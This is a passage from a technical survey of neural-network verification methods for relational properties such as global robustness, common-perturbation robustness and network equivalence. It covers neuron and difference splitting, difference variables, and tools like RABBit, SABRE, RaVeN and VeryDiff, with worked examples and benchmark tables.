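In the one-neuron example, where $x$ and $x'$ are at most 0.1 apart, the triangle relaxation bounds $y - y'$ by 0.55 instead of 0.1. Splitting only the first copy closes the whole gap:

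- If $x \le 0$, then $y = 0$. Since $y' \ge 0$, the difference is at most 0.
- If $x \ge 0$, then $y = x$. Since $y' \ge x'$, the difference is at most $x - x'$, which is at most 0.1.

The second copy stays relaxed throughout. Maximizing $y - y'$ pushes $y'$ down to the lower sides of the triangle, which coincide with the ReLU curve, so relaxing the second copy causes no error on this side of the bound. The proof therefore has two cases instead of one for each of the four phase combinations. Swapping the copies gives the bound on $y' - y$.

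Splitting the second copy instead achieves nothing if the verifier keeps its old neuron bounds. The result is 0.55 in both cases. Recomputing the range of $x$ after the split helps, because $x$ has to stay close to $x'$, but the bound is still about 0.18 when $x' \ge 0$.

The same reasoning applies to any network with one hidden layer and one output. Neurons with positive output weights need splitting only in the first copy, and those with negative weights only in the second. With $u$ unstable neurons per copy, each side of the bound needs at most $2^u$ cases, although the product network has $2^{2u}$ phase combinations. This depends on using the full triangle, since the faster methods with a single lower line also have error on the lower side. In deeper networks, a neuron can sometimes push the output up and sometimes down, so the reduction is less certain.

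### Joint splitting with linked bounds

RABBit, a verifier by Suresh and colleagues, uses both joint and separate trees. Like the verifier from Zeng and colleagues, it certifies the smallest share of $k$ images that stays correctly classified under any common perturbation.

RABBit's method for joint splitting, called strong bounding, picks a subset $S$ of the images and builds a product network with one copy of the original network per image. It scores every undecided ReLU in the product network, splits those with the highest scores and relaxes the rest. The bounding step then has to use both the split constraints and the shared perturbation. RACoon links the copies but can't account for splits, and α,β-CROWN, a leading single-input verifier, handles splits but treats each image separately, so neither existing tool could do this step.

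Suresh and colleagues combine the two methods by giving each split a multiplier, as Wang and colleagues do, and each image a weight, as in RACoon. For each subproblem, they use gradient ascent to maximise RACoon's objective over the slopes, multipliers and weights together. If the result is non-negative in every subproblem, no common perturbation fools the network on all the images in $S$.

Each subproblem has its own weights, so the proof can rely mainly on one image in some subproblems and on another image in others. A split in one copy can also help with the other copies, because it rules out some perturbations and every copy receives the same perturbation.

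Joint splitting reaches few cases per image, as the budget calculation shows. It also proves only that at least one image in $S$ survives, whereas the task is to count how many do. RACoon counts them by passing its linear bounds to a mixed-integer program, but joint splitting gives every subproblem different bounds, which soon makes that program too large to solve.

### Separate splitting with fixed lines

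The other algorithm, strong branching, gives each image its own tree and keeps the number of linear bounds fixed. RABBit first runs RACoon on several subsets of images and saves the coefficients of the resulting lower bounds as targets. For a target $L_t$ and an image $x_i$, it then looks for the largest number $b$ such that

$$L_t \cdot (x_i + \delta) + b$$

stays below the image's margin for every allowed perturbation $\delta$. This is a single-input problem, so the ordinary splitting rules of α,β-CROWN apply. More splitting raises $b$, and the verifier can stop at any time with a valid bound. However many cases the tree has, the output is still one line per target.

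Suppose the perturbation is a single number $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the lower bounds on two images' margins are $\delta - 0.3$ and $0.1 - \delta$. At $\delta = 0.2$ both bounds equal $-0.1$, so they don't rule out a perturbation that causes both images to be misclassified. Now suppose that splitting the first image's copy raises its bound to $\delta + 0.1$. The two bounds then average 0.1 for every $\delta$, so at least one margin is always positive. The bounds don't prove either image safe on its own, since each falls to $-0.9$ at one end of the range.

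RACoon accounts for the links between images by choosing coefficients that make the bounds work well together. Splitting each image's cases separately leaves these coefficients unchanged. But RACoon chooses them before any splitting, so they may not suit the tighter bounds that splitting makes possible.

### The final program

A mixed-integer program combines the results. RABBit first sets aside the images that it can certify individually. For each remaining image it introduces a binary variable $z_i$ that is 1 when the image is certified and 0 otherwise, and it minimises the sum of these variables over all perturbations. The lines from separate splitting force $z_i = 1$ wherever they guarantee a correct classification. Each subset $S$ from joint splitting adds the constraint

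$$\sum_{i \in S} z_i \ge 1.$$

Combining these constraints can prove more than using each one alone. If no common perturbation makes the network misclassify any two of three images, the three pairwise constraints together allow at most one zero, so the network always classifies at least two of the images correctly.

The program needs $O(k)$ integer variables, while the exact encoding needs $O(k \cdot n_r)$. This makes it small enough to solve repeatedly during a run, but RABBit is still an incomplete verifier.

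Like RACoon, RABBit works only on the images that are closest to being certified, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for handwritten digits. It runs separate splitting on these first, then spends the remaining time on joint splitting, starting with the subsets for which RACoon came closest to a proof.

### How much splitting and linking each contribute

Suresh and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks. For each one they ran ten problems with $k = 50$ randomly chosen images that the network classifies correctly, and they allowed $k$ minutes per problem. On the small CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI, with perturbations of up to 5/255, the average verified worst-case accuracy was as follows:

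| | Images treated separately | Images linked |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 49.6% (α-CROWN) | 51.6% (RACoon) |
| Splitting | 53.8% (α,β-CROWN) | 59.8% (RABBit) |

Linking the images adds 2.0 percentage points without splitting and 6.0 with it. Splitting adds 4.2 points without links and 8.2 with them. On this network, splitting adds more than linking, and each adds more when combined with the other. The best competing verifier, another splitting method that treats images separately, reached 55.0%, which is 4.8 points below RABBit.

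Splitting also adds more than linking on the other eight networks. Averaged over all nine, linking alone adds 2.6 points to α-CROWN, splitting alone adds 13.9, and the two together add 18.2. The relative contributions vary a lot between networks. On one digit classifier, splitting alone adds 31.4 points, and linking raises that gain by only 1.6.

Part of this advantage comes from computing time, because RACoon makes a single bounding pass while the splitting methods can keep improving their results until the 50 minutes run out. The comparison between RABBit and α,β-CROWN is fairer, since both split under the same time limit. RABBit was ahead throughout on the three networks for which Suresh and colleagues plotted progress.

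The ranking also depends on the property. When all the images share a perturbation, an image that is robust on its own counts towards the total, so splitting can still prove a lot without linking the copies. Properties like global robustness have no such separate successes, so splitting is useless for them until something links the copies. In the one-neuron example, a verifier that only compares the two output ranges gets a bound of 1 however many cases it examines.

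The separate-splitting and joint-splitting algorithms scored within 0.8 points of each other on all nine networks, and both reached 59.0% on the DiffAI network, although the budget calculation suggests that separate splitting should do much better. Tighter bounds in each joint subproblem may make up for the smaller number of cases. This explanation remains uncertain because RABBit applies joint splitting to selected subsets, not to all 50 images at once.

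A smaller test with $k = 5$ includes RaVeN, an earlier verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh that links the copies at every layer through difference variables. On five networks, RaVeN scored at most 3 points higher than RACoon, and RABBit scored 3 to 16 points higher than RaVeN. This again suggests that splitting helps more than linking the copies more tightly for this property.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

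RABBit always splits individual neurons, whether in joint or separate trees. Fukuda and colleagues split on the difference between two copies instead. Their verifier, SABRE, handles global robustness and starts from the bounds that RaVeN computes.

Let $\Delta z$ be the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies, and $\Delta h$ the difference between its outputs. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. So if $\Delta z \ge 0$, then $\Delta h$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z$, and if $\Delta z \le 0$, it lies between $\Delta z$ and 0. On a graph of $\Delta h$ against $\Delta z$, these cases form two triangles that meet at the origin. When the sign of $\Delta z$ is unknown, a linear relaxation has to cover both triangles and the region between them. If $\Delta z$ ranges over $[-d, d]$, the relaxation allows $\Delta h$ to be as large as $d/2$ even when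 $\Delta z = 0$.

SABRE creates one subproblem with $\Delta z \ge 0$ and one with $\Delta z \le 0$, which leaves a single triangle in each. Both conditions are linear, so SABRE can add each one to the linear program that bounds the output difference.

To see how this helps, take the network

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

on $[-1, 1]^2$, with inputs that differ by $d_1$ and $d_2$, each at most 0.1 in size. The true maximum output difference is 0.2, but the relaxation gives

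$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 + 0.2}{2} + \frac{d_1 - d_2 + 0.2}{2} = d_1 + 0.2 \le 0.3.$$

Splitting on the signs of $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$ gives four cases. If both are positive, the output difference is at most their sum, $2d_1$, which is at most 0.2. If only one is positive, the corresponding neuron contributes at most 0.2 and the other contributes at most 0. If neither is positive, the difference is at most 0. The same four cases also prove the lower bound.

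Deciding individual phases also works here. A tree that decides one neuron's phase in both copies, then the other neuron's where necessary, proves both sides in nine cases. This is more cases than splitting on the sign of a difference takes, because the proof of the upper side uses phases from one copy and the proof of the lower side uses phases from the other, whereas the sign of a difference can be used for both.

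In an example from Fukuda and colleagues, splitting on one copy of a neuron leaves the output difference bounded by $[-0.15, 0.15]$, while splitting on the difference between the two copies gives $[-0.067, 0.15]$. The second range presumably belongs to only one of the two subproblems, since swapping the copies turns each subproblem into a mirror image of the other. A verifier could use this symmetry to skip one of the two subproblems from the first difference split in any global robustness problem.

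### Choosing which difference to split

SABRE's selection rule extends BaBSR, a standard rule for single executions. BaBSR uses the separate terms for each neuron in the dual objective to estimate how much the bound would improve if a split removed that neuron's relaxation. It then picks the candidate with the largest estimated improvement. Each estimate takes constant time because the bounding step has already computed the necessary numbers.

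A neuron's relaxation term counts only when its coefficient in the dual has a particular sign, so the rule distinguishes one-sided cases. For the bound on $y - y'$ in the one-neuron example, the term is 0.5 for the first copy and 0 for the second. The rule therefore selects the first copy, and splitting it completes the proof.

Fukuda and colleagues add terms to the dual for the differences between copies. Fixing the sign of a difference changes that neuron's coefficients in both copies and in the difference itself. The score sums the estimated effects of these changes on the output bound.

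### Why difference splitting is incomplete

Knowing which copy has the larger input doesn't determine whether either neuron is on. If $\Delta z = 0.1$, the outputs differ by 0.1 when both copies are on, by 0 when both are off, and by something in between when only one is on. The triangle contains all these cases, and splitting again on the sign of $\Delta z$ can't separate them.

The identity function, written as

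$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x,$$

shows the problem. Inputs that are 0.1 apart always give outputs 0.1 apart. But once SABRE has fixed $x \ge x'$, its relaxation lets the first term rise by 0.1 and the second fall by 0.1 at the same time, for a total of 0.2. In reality only one term at a time can be active. The sign of $x - x'$ settles both difference variables, so there is nothing left to split and the bound stays at 0.2. Deciding the phases in both copies gives the exact answer in four cases.

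A verifier could regain completeness by splitting individual neurons when difference splits stop helping. Fukuda and colleagues leave this for future work because it is unclear when to switch. They argue that hard problems usually have more differences to split than the time limit allows anyway.

### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues ran RaVeN on 817 global robustness problems, then tried several kinds of splitting on the ones it could not settle. RABBit doesn't handle global robustness, so they adapted its approach by splitting individual neurons. One version scores neurons as BaBSR does, and the other uses the new dual that includes differences. Time limits were 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 for digits, and 30 to 120 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The last four columns count additional problems settled after RaVeN.

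| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN, no splitting | SABRE | Individual neurons, BaBSR | Individual neurons, new dual | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
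| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | 116 |

RaVeN settled 115 problems without splitting, and SABRE settled 204 more. Together they settled 319 problems (39%) and left 498 unsettled. SABRE settled about twice as many additional problems as either version of individual splitting.

The last column helps separate the effect of the kind of split from the effect of which neuron is chosen. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected digit classifier, splitting randomly chosen differences beats splitting carefully chosen individual neurons, so most of the gain there comes from splitting differences instead of individual neurons. On the traffic-sign network, random difference splits do much worse than individual ones, and SABRE does better than individual splits only with its selection rule.

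SABRE's advantage was smaller when Fukuda and colleagues instead searched for the largest input difference $\epsilon$ that each method could certify. They report standardised effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.38 and call them moderate, although by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected digit classifier, however, SABRE often certified a non-zero $\epsilon$ where the other methods certified none.

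### The reversal on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the winner changed with the allowed input difference:

| $\epsilon$ | SABRE | Individual neurons, BaBSR | Individual neurons, new dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 2/256 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 3/256 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences lead to small differences inside the network, so splitting on them removes little error. The relaxation supports this, since a difference that ranges over $[-d, d]$ has at most $d/2$ of slack to remove. They add that each difference split improves the result only slightly and locally in the CIFAR-10 network, because that network has so many unstable ReLUs, and they think this is why the reversal appears only there.

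The experiment can't confirm the first part of the explanation, because more than $\epsilon$ changed between the rows. The box around each image was two, three or four times as wide in each direction as $\epsilon$, so it grew with $\epsilon$, and the time limit rose from 30 minutes to 120. A larger box makes more individual neurons unstable, so individual splitting may have done better at 1/256 partly because there were fewer phases to decide.

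The test with a growing share of perturbed input dimensions makes the role of unstable ReLUs less clear. With an eighth of the dimensions perturbed, all three methods settled 39 to 41 of the 45 problems. With every dimension perturbed, SABRE settled 24, while the two individual splitting methods settled 15 and 17. SABRE's advantage in this test was larger when there were more unstable ReLUs.

### Splitting the shared part of the input

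A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons, provided that the pieces overlap, as in the proposal from Katz and colleagues. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, obtain the overlap by writing each pair as a shared position plus two private offsets. For the one-neuron example, this gives

$$x = 0.95\,e_0 + 0.05\,e_1, \qquad x' = 0.95\,e_0 + 0.05\,e_2,$$

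where $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$. These formulas produce exactly the allowed pairs.

Halving the range of $e_0$ confines both inputs to $[-1, 0.05]$ in one case and $[-0.05, 1]$ in the other. The two cases overlap just enough to include every pair that straddles zero. This one split narrows the range in both copies, so the verifier doesn't have to split each copy separately. With triangle relaxations, the split lowers the bound on $y - y'$ from 0.55 to about 0.14. The verifier can also halve the range of an offset, which affects only one copy. Because the shared position usually has a much larger range than the offsets, Athavale and colleagues rescale the scores before choosing what to split.

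Their tool proved a confidence-based form of global robustness for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and $\epsilon = 0.001$. The proof took 182 seconds when it covered only pairs in which the network was at least 99% confident about the first input, and 6,742 seconds when that threshold was 70%. The number of cases still doubles each time the verifier splits the shared position along another input dimension.

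## What small input differences save

Global robustness and individual fairness let each input range over the whole domain but require the two inputs to be close together. A verifier that links only the inputs loses most of this closeness at the first unstable neuron. In the one-neuron example, separate triangles therefore bound the output difference by 0.55 instead of 0.1. The verifier can preserve the closeness by giving every neuron a variable for the difference between its values in the two executions, and bounding that variable layer by layer.

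### Linear bounds on a difference variable

Because ReLU is monotone and never enlarges a difference, a neuron's output difference $\Delta h$ always lies between 0 and its input difference $\Delta z$. If $\Delta z$ ranges from $L \le 0$ to $U \ge 0$, with $L < U$, two straight lines enclose every possible value:

$$\frac{L\,(U - \Delta z)}{U - L} \;\le\; \Delta h \;\le\; \frac{U\,(\Delta z - L)}{U - L}.$$

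The upper line runs from $(L, 0)$ to $(U, U)$ and the lower line from $(L, L)$ to $(U, 0)$. The upper line has the same formula as the sloping side of the triangle relaxation, except that $L$ and $U$ bound the difference instead of the neuron's own input. Its error at $\Delta z = 0$ is therefore $-LU/(U-L)$, which has the same form as the residue.

In the one-neuron example, $L = -0.1$ and $U = 0.1$, so this error is 0.05, while the residue of the separate triangles is 0.5. Stretching the domain from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-10, 10]$ would raise the residue to 5 and leave the 0.05 unchanged. The bound on the output difference is

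$$y - y' \;\le\; \frac{(x - x') + 0.1}{2} \;\le\; 0.1,$$

which is the exact maximum, and the verifier reaches it without splitting.

The difference variables add no error between layers. Both copies have the same weights and biases, so the biases cancel and $\Delta z^{l+1} = W^{l+1} \Delta h^l$ holds exactly.

With more than one neuron the final bound is usually not exact. In the two-neuron network from Swisa and Katz, let the coordinates of the two inputs differ by $a$ and $b$, each at most 0.1 in size. The inputs to both hidden neurons can then differ by up to 0.2, and the output difference is at most

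$$-\frac{2a - 0.2}{2} + \frac{(a - b) + 0.2}{2} = 0.2 - \frac{a + b}{2} \le 0.3.$$

The true maximum is 0.2, and separate triangle relaxations with linked inputs give a bound of 1.77. When the inputs are ten times closer together, the difference bound falls to 0.03 and the true maximum to 0.02, but the triangle relaxations still give about 1.68. Bounds that use only difference variables are a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$ for a given network, so their error shrinks along with $\epsilon$.

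A verifier normally keeps the individual neuron bounds as well, because they can tighten the result. If a neuron is stably inactive in both copies, $\Delta h$ is 0, and if it is stably active in both, $\Delta h$ equals $\Delta z$.

### Pairs of linear regions

Closeness also reduces the number of cases in an exact analysis. Take a network with one input whose linear regions meet at 99 breakpoints. One execution has 100 regions, and two free inputs have $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ pairs of regions. Now suppose that the inputs are always closer together than the smallest gap between breakpoints. At most one breakpoint fits between them, so they lie in the same region or in neighbouring ones. That leaves

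$$100 + 2 \times 99 = 298$$

pairs, or 199 if the property lets the verifier swap the inputs. The saving shrinks gradually as the inputs move apart. With evenly spaced breakpoints and inputs up to just under ten gaps apart, 1,990 pairs remain.

Two-dimensional inputs allow a similar saving. A single layer of 100 neurons divides the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so two free inputs have about 25.5 million pairs. If no two of the 100 lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, a small enough $\epsilon$ leaves only pairs of regions that touch. Counting the regions themselves, the 10,000 edges between them and the 4,950 crossing points gives

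$$5{,}051 + 2 \times 10{,}000 + 4 \times 4{,}950 = 44{,}851$$

ordered pairs. This is about nine times the number of regions for one execution, instead of 5,051 times.

These savings aren't guaranteed for a given $\epsilon$, because a network can have regions much narrower than $\epsilon$. If all 99 breakpoints lie within an interval shorter than $\epsilon$, all 10,000 pairs can occur. In the plane, 100 lines through one point create 200 regions that all touch at that point, so all 40,000 pairs occur however small $\epsilon$ is. Requiring the inputs to be close often reduces the number of pairs by a large factor, but the relation dimension is still $2d$, so the worst-case exponent doesn't fall.

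### How differences grow with depth

The difference bounds start at $\epsilon$ and can grow with every layer. If no neuron's output differs by more than $D$ in one layer, the inputs to the next layer differ by at most $D$ times the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. That sum is the norm $\|W\|_\infty$ of the weight matrix. With interval bounds alone, the output difference is therefore at most

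$$\epsilon \prod_l \|W^l\|_\infty.$$

If the norm is 3 in each of seven layers, the product is 2,187, and inputs 0.001 apart give a bound of about 2.2.

Some of this growth can be real. In the chain of single neurons with $h^1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h^m = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h^{m-1} - 1)$, each later layer doubles the bound on the difference. After five layers, inputs 0.001 apart give a bound of 0.016, while separate triangles give about 0.97. The 0.016 is exact, because the inputs 1 and 0.999 produce outputs that far apart. After eleven layers the true difference can equal the output's whole range, so even a perfect verifier could not certify a smaller bound.

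In other networks, the growth comes entirely from the relaxation. Stacking copies of the identity function, written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, leaves every difference unchanged but doubles the difference bound at each stage. For inputs 0.1 apart, the bound is 0.2 after one stage, 1.6 after four and 3.2 after five, although no two outputs on the domain $[-1, 1]$ differ by more than 2. Using linear constraints instead of intervals doesn't help here.

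For a single neuron it is easy to calculate when difference variables stop helping. If the inputs differ by at most $D$, the difference variable limits the output difference to $D$, while separate triangles limit it to the residue plus a fixed fraction of $D$. The two bounds are equal exactly when $D$ reaches the neuron's upper input bound $u$. For the neuron in the running example they compare as follows:

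| Input difference $D$ | Separate triangles | Difference variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the advantage disappears well before $D$ reaches $u$. In a deep network, difference variables may therefore help a lot in the early layers but hardly at all in the last ones.

### Interleaved twin-network encoding

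*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) uses these linear bounds to certify a network's robustness over its entire input domain. The method relaxes one copy of the network with ordinary triangles and, for the other copy, relaxes only its difference from the first.

They illustrate the method on inputs in $[-1, 1]^2$ that differ by at most 0.1 per coordinate, with the network

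$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.5x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

The inputs to each hidden neuron can differ by up to 0.15. Interval arithmetic bounds the difference at the input of the last neuron by 0.3, while the linear bounds give 0.25. Combining the two gives a bound of $(0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275$ on the output difference, whose exact maximum is 0.2. Replacing the 0.3 with the tighter 0.25 would lower the output bound to 0.25.

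Wang and colleagues report that their range for the output difference is 1.38 times as wide as the exact one, while separate relaxations give a range 10.9 times as wide. The second figure overstates their method's advantage. It comes from a range with a lower limit of $-2.85$, but their relaxation also confines each output to between 0 and 1.44, so no difference can exceed 1.44 in size. That limit is still about seven times the exact maximum.

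The method bounds larger networks in overlapping pieces of two or three layers, which keeps each optimisation problem small. Within each piece, it uses exact encodings only for the neurons where the relaxation could be furthest off. The number of optimisation problems then grows linearly with the number of neurons, and the number of exactly encoded neurons limits how hard each problem can become.

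The experiments used networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with inputs up to 0.001 apart, and networks that classify handwritten digits, with pixels up to 2/255 apart. For the digit classifiers, the table shows the first of the two reported outputs.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Time | Certified bound | Comparison value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 8 | 0.3 s | 0.0657 | 0.0583 (exact) | 1.13 |
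| Fuel | 16 | 1 s | 0.0653 | 0.0496 (exact) | 1.32 |
| Fuel | 32 | 5 s | 0.0673 | 0.0481 (exact) | 1.40 |
| Fuel | 64 | 50 s | 0.0731 | 0.0452 (attack) | 1.62 |
| Digits, 1 convolutional layer | 1,416 | 4.8 h | 0.578 | 0.347 (attack) | 1.67 |
| Digits, 2 convolutional layers | 3,872 | 3.3 h | 0.874 | 0.453 (attack) | 1.93 |
| Digits, 3 convolutional layers | 5,824 | 3.5 h | 1.521 | 0.519 (attack) | 2.93 |

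The exact mixed-integer encoding took 74 seconds on the network with 32 neurons and did not finish within 24 hours on the one with 64. Reluplex took eight hours on a network with only 16 neurons. The approximate method took 50 seconds on the 64-neuron network, which neither of the other methods could solve.

The true maximum is unknown for the larger networks, so the certified bound is compared with the largest output difference that an attack found near the images in the dataset. The true maximum lies between these two values, and a weak attack could account for part of the ratio. The increase with depth is consistent with the growth of difference bounds, but the number of neurons changes too. The experiments on trained networks also don't separate the effect of the difference variables from that of the exactly encoded neurons.

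A somewhat loose bound can still be enough to prove something useful. Wang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the distance to the car ahead from a camera image in a simulated cruise control system. Their analysis of the controller showed that the system stays safe if the estimate is off by no more than 0.14. They certified that image perturbations of up to 2/255 change the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's error on unperturbed images gives 0.1298, which is within the limit. But 0.0730 is only the largest error in their dataset, so the safety proof depends on the assumption that the error is no larger on other images.

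### RaVeN and the number of pairs

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) extends difference tracking to any number of executions and to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid. Its verifier, RaVeN, bounds every neuron in each execution separately, then bounds the difference between every pair of executions at every layer. It combines all the resulting constraints into one optimization program, which uses integer variables only to express the output relation.

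One of their examples shows that these constraints can prove a property without any splitting, even when both single-input claims are false. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2),$$

and chooses the first class when $h_1 \ge h_2$ and the second when $h_2 \ge h_1$. The point $(14, 11)$ belongs to the first class and $(11, 14)$ to the second. A common perturbation can change each coordinate by up to 6. Moving the first point to $(8, 17)$ makes the network misclassify it, and moving the second to $(17, 8)$ does the same, but these moves need different perturbations.

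Under a common perturbation, the two inputs always differ by exactly $(3, -3)$. The input to the first neuron is therefore always 6 higher in the first copy, and the input to the second neuron is always 9 lower. ReLU preserves these orders, so $h_1 - h_1' \ge 0$ and $h_2 - h_2' \le 0$, where the primes mark the second copy. The sum of the two margins is proportional to

$$(h_1 - h_2) + (h_2' - h_1') = (h_1 - h_1') - (h_2 - h_2') \ge 0.$$

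At least one margin is therefore non-negative, so no common perturbation makes the network misclassify both points. The proof works for any perturbation size, because the perturbation cancels out of the differences.

The differences in this example aren't small, but their signs are fixed. Real images usually differ by far more than the perturbation, and the signs of the differences may no longer be fixed after a layer or two. This may be why RaVeN did only slightly better than RACoon in the comparison by Suresh and colleagues.

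The number of pairs also limits how many executions RaVeN can handle. For $k$ copies of a network with $n_r$ ReLUs, it tracks

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\, n_r$$

differences between neuron outputs. Two copies of a network with 1,000 ReLUs have 1,000 such differences, five have 10,000 and fifty have 1,225,000, each with its own constraints. The verifiers from Zeng and colleagues and from Banerjee and Singh avoid this growth by passing only a few linear bounds per image to the final program. A verifier could also track only the $k - 1$ differences from one reference execution. Bounds for the other pairs would then come from adding two differences, so they would be looser.

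Global robustness involves only one pair of executions. Fukuda and colleagues found that RaVeN used less than 10% of the time limit on average on each of five benchmarks, but without splitting it settled only 115 of the 817 problems. Difference constraints are thus fairly fast to compute but often too loose to finish a proof on their own.

### Two networks on one input

Experiments on equivalence give a cleaner test of difference tracking. Instead of two inputs to one network, Teuber and colleagues compared two networks on the same input in their 2024 work. The second network was usually a pruned version of the first, with some neurons or weights removed. The inputs to the two networks don't differ at all, so every difference comes from the weights. If the networks have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, and earlier outputs $h$ and $h'$, then

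$$\Delta z = W_1\,\Delta h + (W_1 - W_2)\,h' + (b_1 - b_2).$$

When the networks are identical, only the first term remains. With a pruned network, the second term adds new differences at every layer. Its size depends on how large $h'$ can be, so the width of the domain matters again, multiplied by the difference in weights.

The tool VeryDiff represents possible values as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points you can get by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between $-1$ and $1$. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them, and it links the three by using the same multipliers. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region in half.

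The table compares how many equivalence proofs the same tool completed with and without the third zonotope, with two minutes per query. $\varepsilon$-equivalence limits how far the networks' scores may differ, and Top-1 equivalence requires the networks to predict the same class.

| Property and benchmark | With difference tracking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-equivalence, ACAS Xu | 150 | 149 |
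| $\varepsilon$-equivalence, digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 352 | 23 |
| $\varepsilon$-equivalence, digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 equivalence, digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 equivalence, digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |

Tracking differences produced about 15 times as many proofs of $\varepsilon$-equivalence for digit classifiers on one benchmark and 4.6 times as many on the other. The gain was greatest for large input regions, where the version without tracking proved nothing. On ACAS Xu, tracking barely changed the number of proofs and slowed the median query by about a quarter. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so repeated splitting probably makes the regions small enough for separate bounds to work, which it can't do for images with 784 pixels.

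Teuber and colleagues also compared VeryDiff with general verifiers that analysed a product network. On the digit classifiers with 5% of neurons pruned, VeryDiff proved 352 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 175 and Marabou proved 10. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, 110 to 62. They ran every tool on a single processor thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its bounding methods work best on graphics processors.

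### Why some class comparisons don't benefit

Tracking differences slightly reduced the number of Top-1 proofs, because it took time and gave almost no useful information. Suppose the first network scores its chosen class at least $t$ higher than a rival class. If this lead changes by at most $D$ between the networks, the second network's lead is at least $t - D$, so it cannot switch to the rival when $D \le t$. For Top-1 equivalence $t$ is 0, since the first network may barely prefer its chosen class, so any positive $D$ is too large. Teuber and colleagues conclude that this limits difference tracking in general, not only zonotopes.

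They therefore proposed requiring the same class only where the first network is confident. If its confidence is at least $c$, its lead over every rival is at least

$$t = \ln\frac{c}{1 - c}.$$

A confidence of 50% guarantees no lead, 90% guarantees a lead of about 2.2, and 99% a lead of about 4.6. With such a guarantee, difference tracking became useful again. One small network for classifying particle collisions had 10% of its neurons pruned and was then trained further. With tracking, VeryDiff proved equivalence at 90% confidence in 300 seconds. Without it, the tool made four times as many splits in ten minutes but covered only 19% of the input region.

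The overall gain on these particle classifiers was smaller. Both versions solved 70 of the same queries, while 7 others were solved only with tracking and 3 only without it. At a confidence threshold of 99%, tracking made individual proofs up to 677 times as fast, but the speedup shrank as the threshold approached 100%. So few inputs pass a threshold near 100% that bounding each execution separately seems to be enough.

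The speedup also depends on how much the networks' weights differ. On networks that classify rice grains, the median speedup exceeded 100 when the total absolute weight difference was below 20, and it shrank as the difference grew. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Teuber and colleagues suggest this is because deeper networks have a larger total weight difference and because approximation errors build up. The same build-up widens difference bounds in global robustness.

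### Differences and confidence in global robustness

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff's method to two inputs of one network. The weight term disappears, and the initial input difference takes its place. Their tool, TwoSafe, proves confidence-based global robustness, and the same argument about leads applies. The verifier can tolerate a change of about 4.6 in the lead at 99% confidence, but only about 0.85 at 70%. This probably helps explain why TwoSafe's ACAS Xu proof took much longer at the lower threshold, which also leaves more of the domain to cover.

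They also introduced a weaker, symmetric definition, which requires equal classes only when the network is confident about both inputs. A violation then occurs only if one class leads by at least $t$ on the first input and another leads by at least $t$ on the second. The difference between the two classes' scores must change by at least $2t$ between the inputs, so a bound below $2t$ on that change is enough for a proof. This doubles the tolerance, but the definition ignores confident predictions that turn into different, uncertain ones.

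Athavale and colleagues report that TwoSafe handles networks with a wide layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They put the previous limit for confidence-based global robustness at 15 ReLUs, although the 2024 study of the property included networks with up to 50 neurons. The certificate for the 5,824-neuron network from 2022 limits how far a score can change but doesn't establish that the class stays the same.

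## Properties that can be decided one linear region at a time

When two inputs are close together, a verifier often needs to check only pairs of neighbouring linear regions. If both inputs always lay in the same region, it would not need to check pairs at all, because every copy of the network would compute the same affine function. This rarely holds over a whole domain, but some properties can still be verified by checking each region on its own.

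### One pattern for every copy

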